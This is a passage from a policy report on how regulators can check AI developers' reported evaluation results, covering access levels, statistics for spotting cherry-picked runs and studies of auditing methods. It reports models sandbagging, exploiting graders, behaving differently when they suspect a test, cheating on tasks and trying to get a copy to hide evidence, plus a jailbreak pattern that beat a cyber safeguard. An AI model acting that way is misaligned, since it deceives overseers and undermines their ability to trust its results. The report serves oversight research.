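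Grey-box access also lets an inspector read the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next word, or piece of a word, as it writes. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about a pathogen 30% of the time. A black-box inspector who asked the question 100 times would usually estimate that rate to within about nine percentage points. A grey-box inspector could read the 30% after asking once, provided the model answers without reasoning first.

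Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or further training a copy of the model on examples the inspector supplies. If the copy completes 30 tasks after training on only one or two worked examples, the model probably had most of that ability already, and the reported 20 tasks understated it.

A white-box inspector can read and change everything inside the model, including its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and its gradients (how much a small change to any of its numbers would alter the output). The inspector can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a pattern in the activations, such as one that tends to accompany lying. The inspector can also steer the model by adding a pattern to its activations, then observe how its behaviour changes. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists further methods,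 including concept erasure, in which an evaluator removes a concept from the model's internal states to find out whether its behaviour depended on that concept.

Researchers draw the line between grey-box and white-box access differently. Tlaie and Farrell put some gradient tests in the grey-box category, while Charnock and colleagues reserve full access to gradients for white-box. Tlaie and Farrell also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any test on the model but cannot copy it. That would suit a regulator that wants thorough tests without being responsible for guarding the weights.

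### Three levels of access

Inspectors need information from the developer and enough time, as well as a view inside the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that cover all of these. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with the extras listed above | Fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets, direct access to the filters |
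| Information about the developer's own tests | Assertions about its runs, including any conflicting results | Detailed description of its methods | Full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The information category also covers training data, safeguards, and the settings and tools the developer uses to deploy the model. For example, evaluators learn which hazardous topics the training data included at AL1, and get a detailed breakdown of the data at AL3.

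At AL1, the hypothetical developer would tell the inspector whether any other run had conflicted with the score of 20, and the inspector would have to trust the answer. At AL3, the developer would hand over the transcripts and reports, which should include the run that scored 26. A developer can offer different levels of access in different categories, so an inspector might get every transcript but no activations. One kind of access often can't replace another. Charnock and colleagues think some backdoors would be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who had the entire training dataset.

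The three levels correspond to the EU Code of Practice's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Outside evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, which is much less than the Code's 20 business days.

Evaluators with one to three weeks can run the tests they already have and try some basic prompting. They usually can't build new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a run that failed. Deeper access can save a little time, because an inspector who sees the model's output probabilities needs fewer samples, but most methods that rely on deeper access take longer to set up. During a long evaluation, the developer may also keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluators never tested.

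Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 clearly feasible for developers. In January, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may now come close to that.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, form a similar-looking scale, but they describe how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusion.

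At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. They assume even less at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

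Access levels and assurance levels don't correspond number for number. An inspector with AL3 access could study every activation in a model but have only the test logs that the developer chose to provide, and so might reach no more than AAL-1 on whether the developer had reported all its runs. AL3 also concerns tests for dangerous capabilities, whereas an assurance level can cover the company's security, decision-making and internal use of AI.

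A regulator could use the access levels to specify what a legal demand covers, such as transcripts or fine-tuning, and the assurance levels to explain how far anyone should rely on the finding. Brundage and colleagues add that a finding should lapse automatically once its assumptions stop holding, for instance after the developer changes the model.

### What investigators found in blind tests

Researchers can measure how much access helps an inspector by planting a fault in a model and asking people who don't know about it to investigate. In 2025 Anthropic did this with a model it had trained to exploit flaws in the way its trainers scored it. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the three teams that had the model's weights and training data found this hidden objective, and a fourth team that could only send the model prompts did not.

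That supports the case for deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which of the two they needed.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder exercise, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they performed below their true ability in tests. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

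At first, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could prompt the models, read transcripts and use probes on their internals, but could not train them. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three honest models, and described one of the real sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. Their one correct classification came after better prompting raised a model's score on hacking tasks by eight percentage points.

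They then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example sharply raised the scores of the sandbagger they had missed, and they raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one honest model. But they became less confident that the sandbagger they had already caught was sandbagging, so they finished with two of the five models classified correctly, still below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

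Lack of time explains part of that result. The investigators never trained any model on the hacking tasks, the only ones where the second sandbagger underperformed. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed it. A regulator could make the same mistake by demanding deep access but giving its inspectors too little time to use it.

The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, and Taylor and colleagues think the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions than transcripts and prompting did. But the probes also raised false alarms about honest models, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

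Training on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. But if the invented developer's model completes 26 tasks after such training, officials have good reason to doubt that its ability is below the limit of 22, whatever caused the earlier, lower score.

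The exercise involved one investigating team and very few models, so it can't provide reliable error rates. The institute's staff also built the sandbaggers to defeat the investigators, which probably made them harder to detect than a model that had learned to sandbag by accident. But real sandbaggers might resist training better than these did.

### When chat tools beat internal ones

AuditBench, published in February 2026, has many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely revealed their hidden behaviour when asked about it. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation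 counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools also used only the model's outputs, but they had a second AI system write many varied prompts, which raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One of these tools dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue raw text. This is technically black-box access, but customers may not get it.

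Tools that read or changed the models' internals did less well. On the easiest group of models they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and on the hardest they lowered it by 3.8 points. One tool was meant to steer the models towards honesty, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

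Results varied a lot from case to case. The agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 runs by chatting, in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language, and in 15 with each of two of the output-only tools. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover that another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

The agent also failed to use evidence it already had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the tests. An internal tool detected a pattern related to programming contests, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent or a human expert might have followed up on the hint, so internal tools can probably reveal more than these results suggest.

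AuditBench seems to contradict Anthropic's earlier experiment, where the teams with the deepest access succeeded. The difference may be due to the training data, which Anthropic's successful teams had and the AuditBench agent did not. If so, a regulator may learn more from that data than from the model's weights. Nobody has yet tested this directly by giving some teams only the data and others only the weights.

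The way researchers build their test models also affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a model to have a hidden behaviour can damage its other abilities. They took 80 models that other researchers had released, each with a secret rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and retrained them more gently. They tried nine internal tools on both versions. One of them, the logit lens, which translates a model's half-finished computations into words, improved most at finding the secret rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

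In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those with higher general-knowledge scores, with a correlation of 0.76. An internal tool may therefore look weak because someone tested it on a damaged model. But these are correlations in models with one or two billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, so Wang and colleagues' results give little guidance on how well the tool would work for an inspector at a frontier developer.

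### Models that know when someone is testing them

An output-only test is a poor guide to how a model will behave for customers if the model can recognise the test and acts differently during it. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is a particular problem for tests of deception, because a deceptive model may behave well only when it is being tested.

The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarises. The researchers measured how often OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When they removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2%, which is what an ordinary test would have found, to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to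 18.6%. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning as it worked, which standard black-box access does not allow.

Inspectors can look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but they will probably miss most cases. When Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test 0.8% of the time. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. In a later analysis, it put unspoken awareness at 16%.

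The figures for unspoken awareness are less certain than those for o3. Nobody has an independent record of what a model has internally recognised, so it is hard to know how many detections are false alarms, which the UK exercise showed probes can produce. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. This is better evidence than detection alone that the patterns affect behaviour.

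Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume a model is always aware of being tested and that this awareness distorts every black-box result. It recommends giving them, at minimum, the model's unedited reasoning, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and its activations. It also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer used in its own tests, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. For example, if Anthropic suppresses a model's awareness of being tested before it runs its tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

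The proposal for equal access is the most convincing part, because an outsider can't repeat the developer's results without the developer's method. The claim that awareness of being tested distorts every test goes further than the evidence. The o3 experiment measured covert behaviour, which a model might hide if it suspected a test. It doesn't show that awareness lowers scores on laboratory tasks. Apollo Research does this kind of testing professionally, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

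Apollo Research argues that developers will find it harder to train away warning signs in a model's activations than in its outputs. That may be true, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which training hid such signs from internal detectors. In their own exercise, they barred the team that built the sandbagging models from training against such detectors, so even the modest success of probes may overstate how well they would work without that restriction.

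A developer's report can be accurate even if the model was aware that it was being tested. If the developer says its model took covert actions in 13 of 100 tests, the transcripts can confirm that. An inspector would need deeper access to find out whether the figure would be 24 if the model believed the setting was real.

### Access is not evidence

Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, after developers had promised to give evaluators access. The title states the main objection to all this, and the paper asks how to make sure the results are useful. An inspector may get every activation in a model and still not know what they mean, as the AuditBench agent often didn't.

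Outside evaluators share some of this doubt. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that results vary more when tests involve groups of interacting agents instead of a single model.

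Deeper access also can't help if the test doesn't match the claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often cite to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. The invented developer might similarly claim that its model can't help anyone build a weapon because it completed only 20 planning tasks. White-box access could show that the model is poor at those tasks, but the inspector would still know little about whether it could help someone in a laboratory when an experiment went wrong.

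The objection applies most to methods that try to interpret a model's internal states. It applies less to fine-tuning, because an inspector can train a copy of the model and count the tasks it completes without understanding how it completes them. Fine-tuning was also the most useful method in the UK exercise, and it requires only AL2 access. A regulator could reasonably ask for fine-tuning access now and add white-box methods as they improve.

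Fine-tuning still needs correct examples, which are easy to get for a multiple-choice test but much harder for open-ended work. To use fine-tuning on the 100 laboratory tasks, the inspector would have to find an expert who could write a correct plan for a dangerous experiment, and would then have to keep that plan secret.

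## What is the least a regulator must see to verify a reported result?

Fine-tuning, activations and training data are a lot to demand when a regulator only wants to check one number. For the invented developer's claim that its model completed 20 of 100 laboratory-planning tasks, an inspector can start with five questions:

1. Did the developer test the same model that it uses or sells?
2. Did it report every run?
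3. Did the graders mark the answers correctly?
4. Did the testers draw out the model's full ability?
5. Does the test resemble real use?

This arrangement is the report's own, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it. For each question, the aim is to find the smallest item of evidence that answers it. The calculations below assume that the model is equally likely to complete every task and that its results on different tasks are independent.

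### Did the developer test the model it uses?

To check that the tested model is the one that serves customers, a regulator needs to see at least two hashes, one for each model. A hash is a short number computed from the file that holds a model's weights. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash, so if the two hashes match, the weights are the same.

The inspector also needs a list of the settings around the model in both cases, such as its instructions, tools, reasoning effort and safeguards, because two products built on identical weights can behave quite differently.

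A hash that the developer computes alone is only an attestation, so an inspector should watch the computation or perform it. If that is impossible, the inspector can send the same prompts to the tested copy and the public product and compare the answers. This comparison would probably reveal a different model but could miss a small change.

The developer must also keep the tested checkpoint. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access, meaning that outsiders can still use the same version after newer ones replace it. Without that access, an inspector arriving two months later could confirm which model the developer had tested but couldn't repeat the test.

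### Did it report every run?

Suppose the model's true success rate is 25%, above the developer's limit of 22 tasks in 100. Runs of 100 tasks would then average 25 successes, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.33. Only about 15% of runs would have 20 or fewer successes.

If the developer runs the test five times, though, it has five chances to get a low score. The lowest of five results falls, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean:

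25 − 1.16 × 4.33 ≈ 20

There is about a 55% chance that at least one of the five runs scores 20 or less. The developer could report only that run, and every transcript in it would be genuine and every grade correct. The expected lowest score falls as the developer runs the test more often, from about 22.6 with two runs to about 18.3 with ten.

If a developer runs a test several times and publishes only the lowest score, an inspector could read all 100 transcripts from the reported run and find nothing wrong. The least the inspector needs to detect this is a complete run log, with one line for each time anyone started the test on any version of the model. Each line needs the date, the checkpoint, the settings, the score, and a note if the run crashed or somebody stopped it. If the log lists scores of 20, 23, 26, 27 and 29, the inspector can see that the developer published the lowest and that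 the average is 25.

A log of scores and dates is one of the least dangerous things a developer could give a regulator. It contains no laboratory instructions, although it might reveal how many model versions the company trained and when.

The hard part is confirming that the log is complete. Inspectors can compare it with records that the testing team doesn't control, such as the company's list of computing jobs. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should be able to see non-public information, including compute allocation. But a run of 100 questions uses very little computing power, and an employee could do it through an ordinary account, so these records might not reveal it. Sealed logs, which nobody can alter unnoticed, would make it harder to delete a run. A regulator could also require the developer to register each test before starting it, including the number of runs and the marking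 rules, and treat any unregistered run as a breach.

This example assumes that outcomes are independent, which may somewhat overstate how much a developer could gain by choosing among runs. If the model always completed the same 25 tasks and always failed the other 75, every run would score 25 and the developer would gain nothing by choosing. Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Task-by-task results for each run would show where, and would add little to the size of the log.

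Luck can also distort an honest developer's score. A score of 20 in a single run is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate from about 13% to 29%. The developer would need about 1,500 answers to estimate a true rate of 20% to within two points, which is the distance to the limit of 22. Regulators should probably ask for the margin of error along with the score, since a test that can't distinguish 20 from 25 can't reliably show whether a result is within the limit.

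### What rerunning the test can show

A regulator might prefer to run the test itself instead of using the developer's records. Suppose the developer reported that the model completed 20 of 100 tasks, and the model completes 26 when the regulator runs them once. Chance alone could explain the gap, because two runs of the same model would differ by six tasks or more about a third of the time.

To find out how many answers a fair comparison takes, suppose the developer's runs succeed 20% of the time and the regulator's succeed 25%. For a gap of five points to reach the 95% level, each side needs about

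1.96² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 530 answers

Even with more than five runs of 100 tasks each, a true gap of five points would reach the 95% level only about half the time, because luck can shrink the gap as easily as widen it. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires nearly 1,100 answers from each side.

A regulator with access to the model can easily rerun a written test that often. This is harder when an agent works for hours on each task or human experts mark the answers. Rerunning a test also can't replace the log, because even a reliably higher score wouldn't show whether the developer had picked a lucky run.

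### Did the graders mark the answers correctly?

To check the grading, an inspector needs the marking guide and a set of transcripts with their grades. The number of transcripts depends on how common errors are. If graders got a proportion p of the answers wrong, a random sample of k transcripts will include at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of a test's grades are wrong, an inspector needs to check 59 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong grade. A bank examiner looking for misgraded loans would need a sample of the same size. If only 1% of the grades are wrong, the inspector needs 299 transcripts. These figures are for very large tests. For a test with 500 transcripts, the inspector would need 56 at the 5% error rate and 225 at the 1% rate.

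A larger test doesn't need a much larger sample. For OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, an inspector could pick 299 transcripts at random and expect to find at least one error if 1% of all the transcripts contained one. As with the loan files, this would reveal a problem without measuring it precisely.

For the invented developer, three wrongly failed answers would be enough to matter, because correcting them would raise the score from 20 to 23. An inspector would have to read 50 of the 80 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the three. With so few answers, the sensible minimum is to read all 80.

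In automated tests, the grader is often another language model, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). An inspector can rerun that grader on stored transcripts without running the tested model again, and can have experts independently mark some of the same answers.

The marking rules can matter more than the mistakes. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

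- As failures, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40.
- Left out altogether, it was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400.
- As successes, it was over 270 hours.

METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The usual rule gives the lowest figure, which should worry an inspector, because a developer that wants a dangerous ability to look small would benefit from calling a borderline success a cheat. The inspector therefore needs a list of every answer the graders disqualified, with the reason for each. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators report these cases and how much the result depends on them. It cites METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the estimate fell from roughly 13 hours to about six after human reviewers found cheating.

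Faulty tasks, such as those with missing files or a wrong official answer, also lower a score. If ten of the invented developer's 100 tasks were impossible for such reasons, the model would have completed 20 of the remaining 90, or 22.2%, just above the limit. An inspector can find some faulty tasks by looking at those the model failed in every run.

### Did the testers draw out the model's full ability?

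The least a regulator must see here is a record of the settings and the scores from a few runs with increasing budgets. A budget can be the number of attempts, the working time, or the number of tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). If the score stops rising as the budget grows, the developer has some evidence that more effort of the same kind wouldn't help. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

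According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute found that raising only the token budget, from 10 million to 100 million, improved performance on its simulated computer networks by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. The software around the model, often called the harness, can also affect results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work and kept the important parts available.

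Scores that have levelled off show only that one method has reached its limit. A different harness, or fine-tuning on a few correct answers, might still raise them. The inspector should at least be able to rerun some tasks with a better setup and, for high-stakes claims, fine-tune a copy of the model. The record should also count refusals, because a model that refused 15 tasks might have been able to do them.

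A model with a low score may still be likely to complete a task if it can retry. If it has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, ten independent attempts give it about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters if the user can recognise a correct answer, which is often easy in hacking and harder in biology. But retries add nothing if a score of 20% means that the model always completes 20 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 80. A regulator could tell which is the case from the task-by-task results in the run log. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators have measured repeated attempts.

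### Does the test resemble real use?

An inspector must first read the tasks themselves, alongside a description of how people will use the model. An expert can then judge whether a model's ability to plan an experiment on paper is a fair proxy for its ability to help someone in a laboratory. The developer gives up little except secrecy by sharing the tasks, and industry already accepts sharing such material in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an association of AI developers, puts private datasets and specific model vulnerabilities in its tier for private disclosure.

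Even an inspector who has the tasks must use judgment. For example, a developer may have trained its model to refuse or fail tasks that resemble the test without changing how it handles the same request worded differently. The inspector can check for this with similar tasks that the developer has never seen. SecureBio keeps a private set for this purpose and compares models' scores on it with their scores on its other tasks. It also bans developers from training on its tests and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't prepare for particular tasks. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen.

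A regulator that tests the model on new tasks must account for chance in the same way as for a rerun. If the model scored 20% on the old tasks and 25% on the new ones, the regulator would need more than 500 answers to each set before it could rule out chance. Even then, the new tasks might be easier.

Models that recognise a test create a further problem, for which the smallest useful disclosure is the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, which suggests it wasn't underperforming on purpose, and someone who saw only the scores would have had no reason to be cautious about them. But according to OpenAI, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, and in none of the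 samples without that setting.

None of these items fully settles the question, because the answer depends on how people use the model after release. For an ordinary product, a regulator could later compare the test with samples of real use, if privacy law allowed it, but it could not wait for that evidence when the risk is a rare catastrophe.

### What existing standards ask for

Evaluators and developers have already produced a few minimum standards. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard for the "minimum operating conditions" of independent third-party evaluations. Under AEF-1, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators should get enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing. Where relevant, that includes the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it), information about training, known vulnerabilities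 and the developer's own earlier results.

SecureBio helped write the AEF-1 standard and explains how it follows it. It tests model versions as close as possible to the released one and asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. If its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. It chooses its own methods, never accepts payment that depends on the results, and does not let developers redact findings for being unfavourable.

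These rules are good for a new test by an outsider but less useful for checking a test the developer has already run. SecureBio could follow all of them and produce a valid score of 26 without learning why the developer had reported 20.

STREAM, the checklist for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, applies to the developer's own report. It covers all five matters to some extent, but a developer can satisfy it in writing without letting anyone check the evidence. For instance, it includes a question about how many runs produced a reported result. A developer that published one run out of five could answer "one", which would be true of the published figure but would hide the other four runs.

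According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI attested in 2025 that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict its own internal results. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" for METR. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that these answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. By June 2026 the checklist had become part of a longer questionnaire, and OpenAI updated its answers for GPT-5.6 Sol.

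The attestation is the only one of the three that directly addresses unreported results, but it is the hardest to check. The wording "does not contradict" lets the developer decide what counts as a contradiction, and a five-point gap might not count as one. METR warned readers that its 2026 evaluation was not formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information.

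The table shows how far each answers the five questions.

| Question | AEF-1 | STREAM | OpenAI's 2025 attestation on conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model? | Partly: the evaluator tests a version close to release and names it | Asks for the exact version | No |
| All runs? | Only the evaluator's own, though it may see earlier internal results | Asks for the number of runs, not for those left out | Yes, but on the developer's word |
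| Correct grading? | Yes, for the evaluator's own test | Asks for the method | No |
| Strong elicitation? | Partly: depends on the access and time granted | Asks for the method | Indirectly, since a much higher internal score would conflict |
| Close to real use? | Partly: the released settings, where available | Partly: an example task, human scores and what would overturn the conclusion | No |

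A regulator could use STREAM as the form that developers fill in and AEF-1 as the terms for any outside test, and also require a signed statement about conflicting runs, with a penalty if the statement is false. The EU can already fine a developer for misleading answers to a formal request. These three measures would still leave out the complete run log, so the regulator would have to demand it separately.

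OpenAI's playbook has the same gap. Under it, reports should describe the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation and the checks for cheating, which is more than most system cards contain. The budget item includes attempts and retries, but no item covers other runs of the same test that the developer chose not to report.

### Claims that are harder to check than a score

A score is the easiest kind of claim to verify because it concerns past events that left records. A claim about a safeguard's strength concerns attacks that nobody has tried yet, and it makes sense only if the developer says who the attacker is and how much time and money they have. In tests of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had given them, then used OpenAI's Codex to build a tool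 that applied it automatically. Testers limited to simple prompts might have reported that the safeguards held.

Even if 299 attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, the formula for catching grading errors implies only that attacks of that kind probably succeed less than 1% of the time. Real attackers look for an attack that works and then share it, rather than choosing attacks at random.

A company practice, such as monitoring all internal use of a model, is easier to verify. An inspector can draw 299 sessions at random from the company's computing records and check that each one appears in the monitoring logs. If all of them do, the monitoring probably covers at least 99% of sessions. To test whether the monitoring works, the inspector could plant 59 examples of forbidden behaviour. If the system catches all of them, that would suggest it catches at least 95% of such cases. Both checks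 work only if the company hasn't falsified its computing records. Brundage and colleagues think auditors can't yet reach the level of assurance that rules out serious deception.

The hardest claim to verify is that a model has no hidden aims. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents including the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, since a company that catches such open misbehaviour would probably also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

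That reasoning is sensible, but it gives a regulator no pass mark, because both a bad record and a clean one can be grounds for concern. METR concludes that the usual pre-release tests cannot settle the matter, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. Such access can reveal a hidden aim but cannot rule one out, since investigators who had it have still missed faults that researchers planted on purpose.

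The table sets out the minimum for each type of claim.

| Claim | Minimum access | What it can establish | Is any known level enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score, such as 20 of 100 tasks | Model fingerprint, settings, complete run log, marking guide, tasks, and all transcripts or a random sample; black-box reruns, and fine-tuning if the claim is that the model lacks an ability | Whether the figure is true and how far luck or weak elicitation could explain it | Yes for the figure. Only partly for what it implies about real use |
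| A safeguard's strength | The safeguards as released, a version without them, filter responses, and an attacker's likely tools, time and budget | Whether a stated kind of attacker got through | Yes for a stated attack effort. **No known level suffices** to show that nobody can get through |
| The absence of hidden aims | Written reasoning, training data and rewards, checkpoints, incident logs and white-box access | Some hidden aims, if they exist | **No known level suffices** |
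| A company practice | Written policy, system code, independent computing records, a random sample of cases, and private staff interviews | Whether the company followed the practice over a stated period | Usually, if the records are genuine. **No known level suffices** to rule out a determined forgery |

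## How can a result be checked without its secrets leaking?

Most of what a regulator needs to check a score, apart from the run log, could help a rival company, a foreign government or someone planning an attack. It could leak from the developer, the regulator or anywhere between them.

### What a leak could expose

The most valuable secret is the model's weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers an early Llama model, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, cites this as an example of accidental exposure. It also covers training methods, which could let a competitor build a similar model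 without stealing the original.

Evaluation records themselves contain dangerous information. For the hypothetical test of 100 laboratory-planning tasks, the marking guide would describe what a correct plan looks like, and the transcripts would include the 20 plans the model got right. Records of safeguard tests are more immediately useful to an attacker, because they list the prompts that got past the safeguards.

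Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" that it helps considerably, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. The table shows some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

| What the outsider gets | Model theft | Rebuilding the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
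|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Even ordinary prompting is rated a medium risk for theft, because someone who collects enough answers can train a partial imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. Access to evaluation data is rated one of the two least risky kinds overall, but high risk for accidental exposure. The low overall risk is encouraging for a regulator that mainly wants records, provided it can store them safely.

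The ratings are rough. They are based on published research, reported incidents and expert consultations, and some of the risks are still theoretical. Google supported the project. The study covers private evaluators but not government regulators. A regulator would hold files from several developers at once, which would make it a more attractive target than an evaluator working on one model.

### The break-in at a bank regulator

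In February 2025 the OCC discovered that hackers had been reading its email. On February 11 Microsoft noticed unusual activity involving staff mailboxes and a service account, which is an account used by software instead of a person. The account had administrator privileges, and the OCC disabled it the next day (OCC, 2025).

In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC reported a limited number of affected accounts and no sign of impact on the financial sector. On April 8 it told Congress that the breach was a major incident and that the stolen emails included highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition. Banking Dive reports, from a draft letter to Congress, that the hackers had reached more than 100 accounts and roughly 150,000 emails since May 2023, which means they had access for about 21 months.

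Some banks learned from the press how serious the OCC breach was. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citigroup continued to send information electronically, but a source told Banking Dive that it had never made a habit of emailing classified information.

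The banks feared that the stolen data could help someone plan another attack, because they regularly give the OCC reports on their cyber defences and known vulnerabilities. They also worried about National Security Letters, secret government demands that can name the targets of counterterrorism investigations. In April the OCC still couldn't tell them which kinds of data the hackers had taken.

The banks' pause shows that a legal right to information doesn't guarantee a steady supply of it. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". That seems too strong, because the OCC's examiners inside the banks kept their access throughout. AI developers would have at least as good a reason to stop sending files after a breach, and a new regulator might have no staff on site to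 rely on if they did.

Advisers told S&P Global that paper and flash drives, the obvious substitutes, were less efficient. Four trade groups sought a more lasting change in a letter to the Treasury. They wanted regulators to collect only what they need, meet the security standards they impose on banks, and leave sensitive data on the companies' own systems, according to SIFMA's *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*.

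### Reading without copying

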